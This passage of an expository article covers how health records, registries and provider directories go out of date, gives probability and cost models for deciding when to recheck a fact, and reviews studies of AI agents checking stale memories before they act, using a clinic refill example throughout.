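Other comparisons suggest that records miss more deaths when the record keeper has less contact with the patient. *Investigating Primary Care Indications to Improve the Quality of Electronic Health Record* matched 3,638 patients to Massachusetts death records from 2014 to 2021, leaving out later years so that slow reporting would not distort the result. The health records lacked 25.6% of deaths among patients with a primary care doctor and 42.9% among those without one. Lorenz, Asch and colleagues (2005), in *Comparing strategies for United States veterans' mortality ascertainment*, studied 8,813 veterans who had died within a year of receiving government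 health care in California. The veterans' benefits file lacked 28% of the deaths. Deaths usually enter that file when the family claims a benefit such as burial assistance, and they were missing more often for veterans who had not recently been in hospital.

*Concordance* also summarises the agreement among its three sources with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for the agreement expected by chance and negative for anything lower. The reported value of −0.312 suggests that the sources agreed less than if the deaths in each had been assigned to patients at random. *Concordance* attributes this to nearly all the patients being alive.

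The calculation itself also appears to be wrong, because it compares how often all three sources agreed with how often two sources would agree by chance. All three agreed on 97.8% of patients. Two sources choosing at random would agree on about 98.3%, but three would agree on only 97.4%. Comparing the observed figure with the chance figure for three sources gives:

kappa = (0.9785 − 0.9738) / (1 − 0.9738) ≈ +0.18

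The sources therefore agreed somewhat more often than expected by chance, but still weakly. For a clinic, the counts in the table are more useful than either value of kappa because they show which deaths are missing from each source, whereas kappa also includes the roughly 885,000 patients whom every source listed as alive.

### Visits by people recorded as dead

The UCLA patient with 317 later contacts illustrates an easy check for false deaths. If a patient's records show repeated contacts after the recorded date of death, something in them is wrong. Lorenz and colleagues had used this check two decades earlier, when they set aside 229 people whose records showed care more than a month after their supposed death.

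The San Antonio researchers looked for visits to either health system more than a year after the recorded death. They found such visits for 0.35% of the patients whom system B listed as dead, 1.22% of those listed by system A and 8.48% of those matched to the Death Master File. False links probably account for most of the Death Master File cases. Known errors in the file itself are far rarer, at between 0.2% and 1%, and the researchers accepted some matches based on approximate names, which they say carries a higher risk of linking the wrong people.

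Visit records can also be wrong. A clerk may have entered a visit in the wrong chart, or somebody may have used a dead person's insurance. So a visit after a recorded death should lead to a phone call and an identity check before anyone changes the status back to alive.

Activity counts as a warning only if the patient has to take part in it. The dead UCLA patients averaged almost four contacts each, but most were letters, messages and orders the health system had produced itself. A refill request may come from a pharmacy's computer, so a blood test or a conversation in the consulting room is much better evidence that the patient is alive. If the clinic's agent counted its own reminders to Mr Doyle as activity, it would treat each one it sent as more evidence that he was alive.

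The check also misses people who rarely need care. A healthy patient whom the clinic has wrongly recorded as dead may not come back for two years, and nothing in the chart will look unusual until then.

### Doctors who move without telling insurers

Records about doctors go out of date too. Suppose the clinic's agent needs Mr Doyle's cardiologist to approve a refill and takes the phone number from an insurer's online directory. *Characterizing physician directory data quality* (Butala, Jiwani and Bucholz, 2024) compared the directories of five large US insurers, using 449,282 doctors who appeared in at least two of them. Depending on the insurer, 16.5% to 27.9% of its doctors had consistent addresses across the directories, and 16.0% to 27.4% had consistent phone numbers. The doctor's specialty was consistent for roughly two thirds.

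These figures measure consistency, not accuracy. If a doctor works at three offices and one directory lists only two, the doctor counts as inconsistent even though both listed addresses are correct. Five directories can also agree on an office that closed last year. The share of wrong entries could be well below 80%, but the study cannot show how far below.

A telephone test comes closer to measuring accuracy. *Facilitating accurate health provider directories using natural language processing* describes an earlier study of 4,754 dermatologist listings, 45.5% of which were duplicates within the same directory. Callers then tried to book an appointment for a fictitious patient with each of the remaining doctors. Only 48.9% of those doctors could be reached, accepted the insurance plan and offered an appointment. This test does not isolate outdated entries, since a doctor with a correct listing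 may have no room for new patients.

In federal audits of directories for Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance programme for older Americans, 74% of the errors were in a doctor's location or contact details. *Breadth and Exclusivity of Hospital and Physician Networks in US Insurance Markets*, which cites these audits, reports that many of the others involved doctors who had retired or moved away.

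Insurers often don't hear about such changes. One plan employee interviewed for *Medicaid managed care organizations' experiences with network adequacy* said of doctors who change offices, "they don't tell us". Another said that contracts require notice within 30 days but it doesn't always arrive. Butala and colleagues point to the burden on practices, which have to send the same details to several insurers in different formats and on different schedules.

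Address consistency also differed clearly between specialties, at about 42% for general practitioners but only 12% for radiologists, whom patients seldom choose from a directory. The researchers infer that practices keep their details up to date when doing so brings them patients. Radiologists' scores may also be lower because they often work at several sites.

A second directory helps the clinic's agent mainly when it disagrees with the first. At least one entry must then be incomplete or wrong, so the agent can call the office before sending anything. Agreement is weaker evidence, because both insurers may have received the same old details from the practice.

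### Patients who stay on a doctor's list

Family doctors' practices in England have more registered patients than the country has people. *The challenge of opt-outs from NHS data* reports 58.9 million registrations in December 2017 for an estimated population of 55.8 million. By mid-2023 the excess had reached 4.9 million, or 8%, according to *Trends in the shortfall of English NHS general practice doctors*. The surplus entries, often called ghost patients, include people who have died, moved abroad or registered with a second practice.

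In *Correcting for the Inflated Adult Population Denominator*, Venkatesan, Joy and colleagues (2025) examined the lists for October 2021, which had 61.2 million entries for a population of about 56.6 million. Removing duplicates and entries without an age or sex eliminated 3.3 million of the 4.6 million surplus. Much of the surplus therefore came from poor linkage between records rather than from people who had left.

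The researchers then looked for adults with no consultation, hospital stay, laboratory result, Covid test or vaccination since January 2019. They found 1.1 million, or 2.4% of the 46.8 million adults. The number was low partly because the health service tested and vaccinated most of the country during the Covid-19 pandemic. The median age of these inactive adults was 36, compared with 48 for all adults. Many had probably moved away, but some may just have been healthy.

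Removing all 1.1 million would still have left about 1.3 million more adults on the lists than in the population estimate. One likely reason is that someone who saw a doctor in 2019 and emigrated in 2020 still counted as active. The population estimate was also more than a year older than the lists and may have been too low. A long window for counting activity keeps patients who rarely use care on the list, but also keeps many who have left.

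Ghost patients can distort research on treatments. They appear in the data as unvaccinated people who never fall ill, because nobody can record a vaccination or an illness for someone who has left. Venkatesan and colleagues give an example with 9,700 real patients, 3,880 of them unvaccinated, and a vaccine that prevents 70% of cases. Adding 300 ghosts brings the number of unvaccinated people to 4,180 without adding any cases. The disease rate among them therefore seems about 7% lower than it is, and the vaccine's apparent effectiveness falls to 67.7%. (The illness rates listed in the example, 1% and 5%, would in fact give an effectiveness of 80%, falling to 78.5%.)

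This error is small, but it grows with the number of ghost patients. They also distort the clinic's own reports. If 30 of the 1,000 patients on its list have left or died, its flu vaccination rate will look too low, and the agent may spend time sending reminders to people who can't respond.

### Cancer patients who appear never to die

Many cancer registries assume that a patient is alive unless they find a matching death record. *Five ways to improve international comparisons of cancer survival* (Andersson, Myklebust and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "immortals" for patients whose deaths will never reach the registry. Some died after moving away, and others had a name or birth date that did not match the one on their death record.

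Registries often report relative survival, the share of patients still alive divided by the share of similar people in the general population who are still alive. A value of 100% means that patients survive at the same rate as similar people. A few "immortals", patients whose deaths the registry missed, can greatly inflate this number after many years. Suppose 1,000 elderly patients have all died within 30 years, but the registry missed 10 of the deaths, 5 of them in the first five years. If 500 patients were actually alive after five years, the registry shows 505, a small error. After 30 years it shows 10 survivors instead of none. If only 4 in 1,000 similar people live that long, relative survival appears to be 250%.

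German cancer registries had a similar problem. In *Detection of missed deaths in cancer registry data to reduce bias*, Dahm, Barnes and Kraywinkel (2023) analysed almost five million patients from 15 registries and calculated a 20-year relative survival of 140%. They wrote a program that looks for patients listed as alive who are unusually old and have survived unusually long compared with patients known to have died. It removes the most suspicious ones and repeats the search until survival looks plausible. Removing 23,280 patients, equal to 0.9% of all deaths, lowered the estimate to 51%.

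The program is designed to stop at a plausible result, so the 51% does not prove that it removed the right people. Dahm and colleagues tested it on more complete US data by relabelling some dead patients as alive. The program found 27% of the relabelled patients when they made up 1% of the dead, and 38% when they made up 5%. On average, about 14% of the patients it classified as missed deaths were alive. For melanoma, which many patients survive for decades, 52% were alive. The researchers estimate that the true share of missed deaths in Germany was roughly 2.5%, well above the 0.9% that the program found.

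The method is almost useless for recent deaths. When 5% of deaths were relabelled, apparent five-year survival in the US data rose from 64.8% to 67.7%, and the program lowered it only to 67.6%. A clinic could also search its charts for patients aged over 100, as some cancer registries do every year. This would find some very old errors but would miss Mr Doyle, who died a few weeks ago at an ordinary age.

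Short-term estimates can also be wrong if a registry misses enough deaths. *The impact of National Death Index linkages on population-based cancer survival rates* (Johnson, Weir and colleagues, 2013) compared survival in three US states with and without the national index. The table shows the effect of relying on state records alone.

| State | Deaths missed within five years | Overstatement of five-year survival, all cancers | Overstatement for lung cancer |
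|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1.5% | 0.9 points | 1.4 points |
| Colorado | 4.9% | 2.6 points | 4.3 points |
| Idaho | 7.4% | 4.2 points | 7.5 points |

The error is larger for lung cancer because more of these patients die, so the registry can miss more deaths. The researchers attribute part of the difference between states to migration, since Californians were less likely to move to another state. *Using the National Death Index to Identify Duplicate Cancer Incident Cases* found that Florida's own records included 91.6% of its cancer patients' deaths between 1996 and 2005. About nine in ten of the missing deaths had occurred outside the state.

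Leaving out every patient the hospital has lost contact with can create the opposite error. *Accuracy of Outcome Ascertainment in Long-Term Mortality After Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting* compared two ways of following the same heart surgery patients. The hospital's records covered few of them in later years, and estimates based on those records overstated late deaths compared with a more complete follow-up. If healthy patients stop coming while the hospital still hears about many of the deaths, the patients it can track will have a higher death rate than the whole group.

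A third option is to record that a patient's status is unknown. *Strengthening human immunodeficiency virus surveillance through systematic data cleaning* describes a clean-up of Guyana's national HIV registry that verified 1,308 deaths and classified some other patients as "long-term disengaged". The researchers acknowledge that this group may include people whose deaths were not documented. The clinic could use a similar category for a patient who hasn't visited or answered for a long time. The agent would then stop counting him in its vaccination rate and ask staff to try to reach him, but it wouldn't cancel his prescriptions as if he had died.

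## Estimating whether a fact has changed and whether to check it

A clinic with thousands of patients can't call each one before every refill. It has to choose which facts to check by estimating how likely each is to have changed and weighing the effort of checking against the harm it might prevent.

### How doubt grows with time

The simplest model gives each fact a hazard rate h, the chance per unit of time that a fact which still holds will change. Over a short interval Δ, the fact survives with a chance of 1 − hΔ. To survive a longer time t, it has to survive every short interval within it. Multiplying these chances together gives a number that approaches e^(−ht) as the intervals get shorter, so:

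chance of change after time t = 1 − e^(−ht)

Suppose a hospital patient's bed assignment has a hazard rate h of 0.2 a day. After 30 days, ht is 6 and the chance that the patient has left that bed is 99.8%. Home addresses change far more slowly. If 10% of patients move in a year, h is about 0.105 a year, and the chance of a move within 30 days is about 0.9%. An agent that trusts every 30-day-old record equally will therefore have the wrong bed for nearly every patient, even though nearly all its addresses are still correct.

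The time t is measured from the observation time. On 1 July, 120 days have passed since Mr Doyle's visit on 3 March. If 4% of patients like him die each year, the chance that he has died since the visit is about 1.3%. If a nurse had spoken to him by phone on 20 June, t would be 11 days and the chance would be about 0.1%. But a call resets t only for the facts it confirms. This call would confirm that Mr Doyle was alive, but t for his choice of pharmacy would still be 120 days unless the nurse asked about it.

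Like an automatic refill request, an insurance claim doesn't prove that anyone has seen the patient. *Claims-Based Definition of Death in Japanese Claims Database* uses the term "zombie" claims for those issued a month or more after the claim that recorded the patient's death. Such a claim shouldn't count as new confirmation that the patient is alive.

The clinic can estimate h from its own calls. Suppose staff reach 200 patients whom nobody has contacted for 18 months and find that 30 have moved. Setting 1 − e^(−1.5h) equal to 15% gives an h of about 0.11 a year. The true rate is probably higher, because patients who have moved are harder to reach.

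### Why one rate does not fit every patient

A single death rate for all patients would be wrong for most of them. *Optimal Indicator of Death for Using Real-World Cancer Patients' Data* (Jang, Kwon and colleagues, 2022) followed 40,970 people in South Korea with newly diagnosed cancer for up to ten years. About 31% died during the study, but only 1.5% of those with thyroid cancer did, compared with 71% of those with pancreatic cancer. An agent that used the average would make many needless calls to thyroid cancer patients and too few to pancreatic cancer patients.

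An average rate can even give the wrong total. Suppose 900 of a clinic's patients have a death rate of 0.01 a year and the other 100, who are seriously ill, have a rate of 0.5. Applying the average rate of 0.059 to all 1,000 patients gives 255 deaths in five years, but calculating the two groups separately gives 136. The average rate gives too many deaths because most of the seriously ill patients die early, leaving mainly people with a low rate.

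Rates also change over time. The risk of death rises with age, and an insurance plan is more likely to change at the annual renewal date than in an ordinary week. In these cases, the clinic can replace ht with the sum of the daily rates since the last observation. It should also raise the rate when it learns something that makes a change more likely. If Mr Doyle's chart shows a hospice referral in April, a 4% annual risk is far too low.

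### Learning from the absence of a report

If the clinic searches a death register and doesn't find Mr Doyle, he is less likely to have died, but how much less depends on how many deaths the register misses. Let d be the chance of death before the search and s the register's sensitivity. A patient can be absent because he died and the register missed it, which has a chance of d(1 − s), or because he is alive, which has a chance of 1 − d. Together these add up to 1 − ds, so:

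chance of death given no report = d(1 − s) / (1 − ds)

Among the seriously ill UCLA patients, 30.7% had died, and the charts had recorded 81.2% of those deaths. With d = 0.307 and s = 0.812, the formula gives 7.7%, which matches the observed share of patients listed as alive who were dead. This match doesn't test the formula, because both inputs come from the same count of patients as the observed share.

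The next table applies it to three estimates of the share of deaths listed in the public Death Master File: 16% in 2025, 50% soon after state records were removed in 2011, and 92% before the removal.

| Chance of death before the search | Register lists 16% of deaths | Register lists 50% | Register lists 92% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (Mr Doyle) | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
| 30.7% (the UCLA patients) | 27.1% | 18.1% | 3.4% |

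With the lowest sensitivity, a search that finds nothing barely changes the estimate. The sensitivity figure also has to account for how recently the person might have died. Suppose a register eventually lists half of all deaths but takes 30 days to add each one. If Mr Doyle died in the last 30 of his 120 days without contact, the register can't list him yet, so its sensitivity for him is about 38%.

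The formula assumes that the register never lists a living person as dead. Rare false reports hardly affect the result when the search finds nothing, but they matter when it finds a match. If the register wrongly lists a share f of living patients, then:

chance of death given a report = ds / (ds + (1 − d)f)

With d at 1.3%, s at 50% and f at only 0.1%, this gives 87%, so about one report in eight would be about a living patient. False reports can also come from signals that have several possible causes. *Thirteen Years of Reconstructive Breast Surgery in a Korean Tertiary Practice* included 41 patients whose national health insurance had lapsed. Coverage ends when a person dies, but it can also end when they emigrate or move to another public programme, so the main analysis did not count these patients as dead.

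The formula also assumes that a patient's risk of dying is unrelated to the chance that the register misses the death. Suppose a clinic has two groups of equal size. In one, 10% have died and the register lists 90% of the deaths. In the other, 50% have died and it lists 70%. Among patients with no reported death, 1.1% of the first group and 23% of the second are dead. The combined figures give 10.3%, which is correct for the clinic as a whole but much too high for the first group and much too low for the second. Sanz Vidorreta and colleagues found a mild version of this problem at UCLA, where deaths were missing from the charts more often among older patients. The 7.7% is therefore probably too low for the oldest patients.

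Searching a second source helps only if it lists deaths that the first one misses. Two independent registers that each list half of all deaths would together list 75%. If both get their data from the same funeral homes, the second may add nothing.

### When patients themselves go quiet

A long gap in a patient's activity can also be evidence of death. Jang and colleagues counted a cancer patient as dead if a hospital had recorded the death or if 365 days had passed since the patient's last insurance claim. This rule identified 96.7% of the deaths and misclassified 1.3% of living patients. With a 90-day gap, it identified more than 99% of the deaths but misclassified more than 8% of living patients, which would mean counting more than 2,000 living people as dead.

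A gap of 90 days is too short because living patients often have one. Their longest gap between visits was typically 85 days for all cancers and 100 days for thyroid cancer. Even with the 365-day rule, 36 of the 127 thyroid cancer patients (28%) classified as dead were alive, compared with 9 of 1,863 lung cancer patients (0.5%). The rule made few mistakes in either group, but so few thyroid cancer patients had died that the mistakes were a large share of the patients it classified as dead.

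Cancer patients also see doctors often, but for a healthy person who visits the clinic every other year, a gap of 365 days means little. And if the clinic's agent waited a year before doubting that Mr Doyle was alive, it could send 12 more monthly refills.

Some signals make a change likely without proving it. Suppose the post office returns letters for 40% of patients who have moved and 1% of those who haven't. A returned letter then multiplies the odds of a move by 40, which raises a 5% chance to about 68%. Search engines use similar evidence to decide which web pages to fetch again. In *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals*, Busa-Fekete and Zimmert (2025) propose a method for using signals, such as alerts from websites, that can be false or miss a change. They also aim for it to work fairly well for pages with poor signals. A clinic should take the same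 care with patients who live alone, since there may be nobody to return their letters or report their deaths.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a check costs c and catches a share s of real changes, and acting on an outdated fact causes a loss L. If p is the chance that the fact has changed, acting without a check has an expected loss of pL. With a check, the expected cost is c + p(1 − s)L, because the clinic pays for the check and still suffers the loss when the check misses a change. The check is cheaper when:

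p > c / (sL)

If a telephone call costs $2 in staff time, reveals 80% of changes and prevents a $50 loss when it reveals one, it is worth making when the probability that the fact has changed is above 2 / (0.8 × 50), or 5%.

With the hazard rates above, the probability that a fact has changed since it was last observed reaches 5% after about six hours for a bed assignment, about six months for a home address, and about 15 months for whether Mr Doyle is alive. If the rates are right, a clinic could use these times as fixed refresh intervals.

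The estimated probability that Mr Doyle has died is 1.3%, which is below the threshold, so under the rule the agent should not call him, even though he has in fact died. The rule minimises the average cost and can't prevent every mistake. In 1,000 refills for patients like him, about 13 would be for someone who had died. Calling all 1,000 patients would cost $2,000 and prevent about $520 of losses.

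The answer changes if L includes losses from later actions, because an undetected death can lead to another wasted refill every month. If one call would prevent five such losses, L is $250 and the threshold falls to 1%, so the clinic should call Mr Doyle. Counting only the next refill understates the value of checking.

Some losses, such as a widow's distress, are hard to value in money, but the rule depends only on the ratio of L to c. In the original example the ratio is 25, which means the clinic is willing to make up to 25 calls to prevent one wrong refill. Staff may find it easier to judge how many calls are worth making than to put a monetary value on distress.

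A check can also give a false alarm. Someone who answers the phone may say that Mr Doyle no longer lives there because the caller dialled the wrong number. If this happens for a share f of unchanged facts and each false alarm costs F, the clinic should check when:

p > (c + fF) / (sL + fF)

With f at 2% and F at $100, the threshold rises from 5% to 9.5%. If a false alarm stops an essential medicine and F is $500, the threshold rises to 24%. This is another reason to let a doubtful result delay a refill but not end it.

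### Checks that cannot change the action

The loss L depends on what the agent is about to do, so the same fact may need a check before one action but not before another. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?*, give the example of a delivery address stored 60 days ago. An agent can send routine printed documents there without checking, but should confirm the address before sending something valuable. The address has the same age and source in both cases, so any score based only on the stored fact would also be the same.

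A check is worth making only if some possible result would change the agent's action. Wang and colleagues show that if the agent will take the same action regardless, a check cannot reduce the expected loss from that action on average. A good result lowers the estimated risk and a bad one raises it, and these changes cancel out when averaged over the possible results.

The agent can also decline to act, which has its own cost. Suppose an address has a 10% chance of being wrong, checking it costs $1 and gives the right answer 90% of the time, and not sending the parcel costs $10. The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

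| Loss if the parcel goes to the wrong address | Send without checking | Check first | Do not send |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | **$1** | $2 | $10 |
| $200 | $20 | **$4.80** | $10 |
| $1,000 | $100 | $11 | **$10** |

Checking the address is a waste for the $10 parcel because the agent should send the parcel whatever the result. For the $1,000 parcel, the check isn't reliable enough to justify sending. Even after it confirms the address, a 1.2% chance of error leaves an expected loss of about $12, so not sending is still cheaper. The check is worthwhile only for losses between about $31 and $720. A more reliable check would raise the upper limit, and a perfect one would remove it.

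Wang and colleagues built a program called AMV-Guard that applies this reasoning before an agent acts. In one experiment, they varied the size of the loss while keeping the action and the evidence the same. The program checked 0% of the low-loss cases, 15.8% of the medium ones and 62.8% of the high ones. It let no harmful actions through in the high-loss cases, while a version that ignored the size of the loss let them through in 64.2% of those cases.

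The program also has to estimate p. The confidence recorded with a memory was a poor guide, differing from the actual share of correct memories by about 32 percentage points on average. Adjusting the estimates using cases with known answers reduced the difference to about 8 points.

In a simulated set of phone tools, AMV-Guard approved no harmful actions and did 34% less checking than a fixed policy with the same information, but an approved action went ahead in only 44% of cases. In a second environment, where the researchers used only the core of the method, 7.9% of cases ended in a harmful action that AMV-Guard had approved, compared with 19% ending in a harmful action without checks. Agents also completed fewer tasks with AMV-Guard (28%) than without checks (35.5%). Someone has to specify the losses for AMV-Guard, and it can't check a fact unless it has identified that the action depends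 on that fact.

### Which memories agents choose to check

Agents that can check only a few facts need to check the ones whose change would matter most. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (Nakayashiki, 2026) tests whether they do. In the test, an agent working for a software company inherits six one-line memories, each linked to an archived record. It may open two of the records and then must choose one of five business actions.

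One memory contains a warning not to repeat a discount that attracted customers but reduced renewals. In half of the episodes, a later record replaces that warning with approval to use discounts in response to price competition, because the drop in renewals came from an error in the analysis. The agent sees this correction only if it opens the record behind the memory. Three days after the agent chooses what to check, a competitor cuts prices again, which makes a discount tempting.

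The first run covered six models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. When the advice was out of date, the agents followed it in 116 of 150 episodes (77%). The figure was 75% both in a repeat with new wording and in a second scenario about choosing a supplier. In the first run, agents opened the relevant record in about 20% of all episodes where the memory contained the warning. Choosing two records at random would have included it 33% of the time. When Nakayashiki removed the warning from the memory, agents opened the record 67% of the time.

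In the first run, all 32 agents that opened the record on their own initiative and saw the correction acted in line with it, compared with 2 of the 118 that did not see it. Nakayashiki then redirected one of the two checks to the relevant record. The table shows how many decisions agreed with the current record.

| Experiment | Agent chose both checks | One check redirected |
|---|---|---|
| First run, six models | 34 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
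| New wording | 38 of 150 | 147 of 150 |
| Supplier scenario, corrected version | 36 of 150 | 146 of 150 |
| Repeat with the conditions in mixed order | 24 of 150 | 145 of 150 |
| Ten other models | 92 of 250 | 247 of 250 |

The effect was smaller in the original supplier scenario, where correct decisions rose from 38 to 130. The scenario gave the agent three days to replace a supplier, but the record mentioned a six-week set-up, so some agents had a good reason to refuse. Nakayashiki corrected the text and reran the experiment.

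Delivering an unrequested record does not by itself explain the improvement. In the mixed-order repeat, a check was redirected to an unimportant record unless the agent had asked for the important one. The agent made 35 correct decisions out of 150 under this condition.

Agents opened the right record in 5% of episodes with one check, 17% with two, 42% with three and 89% with four. They therefore seem to give the warning a low priority, but they don't avoid it altogether.

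#### A date label and a one-sentence rule

Nakayashiki next added the date of the latest source record to each memory. Three of the six memories had a newer record, including the one with the outdated advice. The label did not measurably help. Agents opened the important record in 15.3% of episodes with the label and 19.3% without it. The 95% interval for the difference was −11.3 to +3.3 percentage points, so a small benefit is still possible. Agents did more often open the record for another memory that had a newer one, in 77% of episodes, up from 61%. Agents could tell from the label that something had changed, but not whether the change affected the decision. The instructions also told agents that the archive would return the "original" record, which may have discouraged them from using it to look for updates.

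Agents did much better with a one-sentence instruction to prioritize memories that state a limit on an available action. Nakayashiki tested it with three such memories, only one of which was out of date. When agents had two checks, correct decisions rose from 16 out of 150 to all 150. A similar instruction to check the oldest memories made no difference when agents had one check.

The perfect score partly reflects the test's design. An agent that followed the instruction and checked two of the three warnings at random would find the outdated one two times in three. When allowed only one check, agents chose the outdated warning 44% of the time, a little above the 33% expected by chance, and two of the six models fell below that baseline. The outdated warning also blocked the most tempting action. In a clinic, the outdated fact could just as easily be an address or a consent form that doesn't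 restrict anything the agent is trying to do.

#### What the redirected check does not show

Nakayashiki had to know in advance which record mattered in order to redirect a check, and a deployed agent does not know this. The experiment measures how many mistakes two well-chosen checks could prevent, but it does not show how to choose them. The agent also received the redirected record without asking for it and at the top of the list, which might have drawn its attention to the correction. In a separate test, listing the record second made almost no difference.

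The experiment also does not prove that the agents chose badly on average. When the warning was still valid, they made the right decision in 149 of 150 episodes without the redirected check. If such warnings rarely go out of date, checking something else might be sensible. Under the cost rule, checking the warning is worth more when both the chance of change and the resulting loss are high, but Nakayashiki did not measure how often warnings become outdated in real systems. The experiment also does not show why agents neglect to check warnings. Earlier work by Nakayashiki found that agents mostly check memories that support the plan they already have, which fits these results.

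### Spending a limited budget of checks

In *ERRAND*, Wu, Ding and Huang (2026) propose a method for choosing checks without knowing which facts have changed. Their agent works in a simulated world of places, paths and prices. It starts with 26 true facts, some of which later change without notice. At each of 2,000 steps, it either works on a task or makes a check, so checking takes time from its work.

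ERRAND first estimates the chance q that each fact is out of date. The simple hazard model assumes that a change is permanent, but a closed path can reopen. ERRAND therefore uses two rates, λ for leaving the recorded state and μ for returning to it:

q after time t = q∞ + (q at the start − q∞) × e^(−(λ+μ)t), where q∞ = λ / (λ + μ)

Suppose a pharmacy has a drug in stock today, the drug runs out at a rate of 0.01 a day, and new stock arrives at a rate of 0.1 a day. The chance that the drug is out of stock rises and levels off near 9%. The one-way model would put the chance of change after a year at 97%, which is the chance that the drug has run out at least once, not the chance that it is out of stock now.

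The method then estimates what a check would be worth. Let ℓ be the loss from using an outdated fact and g the benefit lost by not using a true one. If the agent is using the fact, a check can save qℓ. If it has set the fact aside, a check can recover (1 − q)g. ERRAND takes the smaller of the two:

value of a check = min(qℓ, (1 − q)g)

With ℓ at $30 and g at $10, a check is worth the most, $7.50, when q is 25%. Its value falls to $0.60 when q is 2% and to $0.50 when q is 95%. A check that costs $2 is worthwhile only when q is between about 7% and 80%. Without checking, the agent should use the fact if q is below that range and set it aside if q is above it. When the possible change is a patient's death, the upper limit would be close to 100%, because wrongly withholding medicine from a living patient makes g very large.

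ERRAND multiplies this value by how often the agent uses the fact and how long the answer is likely to stay useful, with a discount for distance, then divides the result by the cost of the check. The agent checks the fact only if the final figure exceeds a minimum, which rises when the budget is tight and falls when there is money to spare. Before paying for a check, ERRAND uses what the agent sees during its ordinary work. A clinic could do the same by confirming addresses when patients come in and calling only those who don't.

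Wu and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-8B, a small model. The table shows the agent's success on steps that depended on the facts, under three limits on how many actions per hundred steps it could use for checks.

| Checking policy | Limit of 6 | Limit of 12 | Limit of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% |
| Random checks | 55.1% | 60.8% | 66.2% |
| Checks at fixed intervals | 58.1% | 61.4% | 64.9% |
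| Most doubtful fact whenever the budget allows | 57.8% | 61.9% | 66.2% |
| ERRAND | 65.8% | 71.9% | 71.5% |

Doubt alone is a poor guide to what to check, because with a limit of 12, checking the most doubtful fact was hardly better than checking at random. Without a limit, the policy of checking the most doubtful fact used 70.7% of its steps on checks and succeeded only 67.4% of the time. ERRAND stopped checking on its own after using 11.0% of its steps on checks, and it succeeded 71.4% of the time. Its advantage was greatest on tasks that depended on facts missing from the agent's initial notes.

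The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. The largest loss, 13 percentage points, came from giving confirmations and contradictions the same weight when updating q. A clinic's agent would make this mistake if it treated a returned letter and a conversation with the patient as equally good signs of contact.

An agent also needs correct facts to replace the outdated ones it finds. Wu and colleagues gave one agent perfect knowledge of which facts were out of date and had it ignore those facts. It succeeded on only 53.8% of the steps because it had no replacements for them.

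Wu and colleagues preregistered a prediction that ERRAND would beat the policy of checking the most doubtful fact on both measures of success, while using less of its budget, under at least two of the three limits. It did so under only one. With the tightest limit, both policies used their whole budget, and with the loosest, they were about equal on steps where the agent used a stored fact. With a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, ERRAND's advantage under a limit of 12 fell from 10 percentage points to 2.1. The researchers did not test a larger model, so it is unclear whether the advantage would increase further with model size.

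Checking is also more useful in the simulated world than it would be in a clinic. When the agent reaches a place, it can see for certain whether the path is open, whereas a death register may miss a death and a phone call may go unanswered. At the rates the researchers set, each fact would go out of date roughly two to nine times in a run, so most checks had a good chance of finding a change. Patients' addresses change much more slowly, so far more of a clinic's calls would only confirm what is already in the chart.

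## Refresh schedules, expiry dates and periodic reconfirmation

Deciding each time whether to check a fact takes work, so most systems follow a fixed rule. The clinic could refetch each fact on a schedule, let it expire unless somebody renews it, or rely on the source to send an update when the fact changes.

| Design | What triggers an update | Main cost | What silence means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refetch on a schedule | The calendar | Fetching facts that have not changed | Nothing, or that the refresh program has stopped |
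| Expire unless renewed | The age of the fact when the agent wants to use it | Renewals, and true facts set aside because nobody renewed them | The fact is unconfirmed |
| Source announces changes | A change that the source notices | Building and monitoring the channel | No change, a change the source missed, or a broken channel |

### How fresh a schedule keeps a copy

Suppose an agent refetches a fact every T days, and the fact changes at random with hazard rate h. The copy is correct just after each fetch, and the chance that it is still correct t days later is e^(−ht). Cho and Garcia-Molina, in *Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness*, average this chance over the whole interval:

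average freshness = (1 − e^(−hT)) / (hT)

The bed assignments in the hazard example change at a rate of 0.2 a day, so a daily fetch keeps 91% of the copies correct on average, and a weekly fetch keeps 54%. For home addresses, one check a year is enough to keep 95% correct. If an agent fetches a fact as often as the fact changes on average, the copy is correct only 63% of the time, because some changes come soon after a fetch and go unnoticed until the next one. Keeping 80% of copies correct takes about two fetches per change.

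Refetching each item at regular intervals also keeps more copies correct than making the same number of fetches on items picked at random. With random picks, an agent that fetches items as often as they change keeps only 50% of its copies correct, because some items go a long time without being refetched.

The formula assumes that changes come at random and at a steady rate. Cho and Garcia-Molina tested this by fetching about 720,000 web pages every day for four months in 1999, and the gaps between changes fitted the assumption well. Insurance plans would not fit it, because many change on 1 January. A clinic that checks plans once a year should do so in early January, because a December check goes out of date within weeks.

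Freshness here also means agreement with the source, which may itself be out of date.

### Why checking the fastest-changing facts can waste a budget

Cho and Garcia-Molina prove that when facts change at different rates and the number of checks is limited, checking them all equally often keeps more copies correct than checking each in proportion to how often it changes. Under the proportional schedule, a fact that changes five times as often as another is checked five times as often.

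They explain why with an example of two items, one that changes nine times a day and one that changes once a day, and a limit of one check a day. At midday, there is a 50% chance that the slow item has already changed. If it has, a check makes the copy correct for the remaining half day, so the expected gain is a quarter of a day. The fast item will change again within a ninth of a day, so the same calculation gives an expected gain of only 1/36 of a day.

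In a larger example, five items change between one and five times a day, and the budget allows five checks a day. The table shows how three policies divide the checks. The last row gives the freshness under each policy, calculated with the freshness formula.

| Changes per day | Checks in proportion to changes | Equal checks | Best division |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 1.15 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.36 |
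| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 1 | 1.14 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 1 | 0 |
| Average share of copies correct | 31.7% | 36.5% | 37.4% |

The best division of refreshes gives none to the item that changes most. An agent should look that item up whenever it needs it, as the clinic would with a patient's bed, rather than rely on an old copy.

This result assumes that every copy is equally important and is either right or wrong. If the aim is to limit how long copies have been out of date, the best schedule checks faster-changing items slightly more often, from 0.84 times a day for the slowest item to 1.09 for the fastest.

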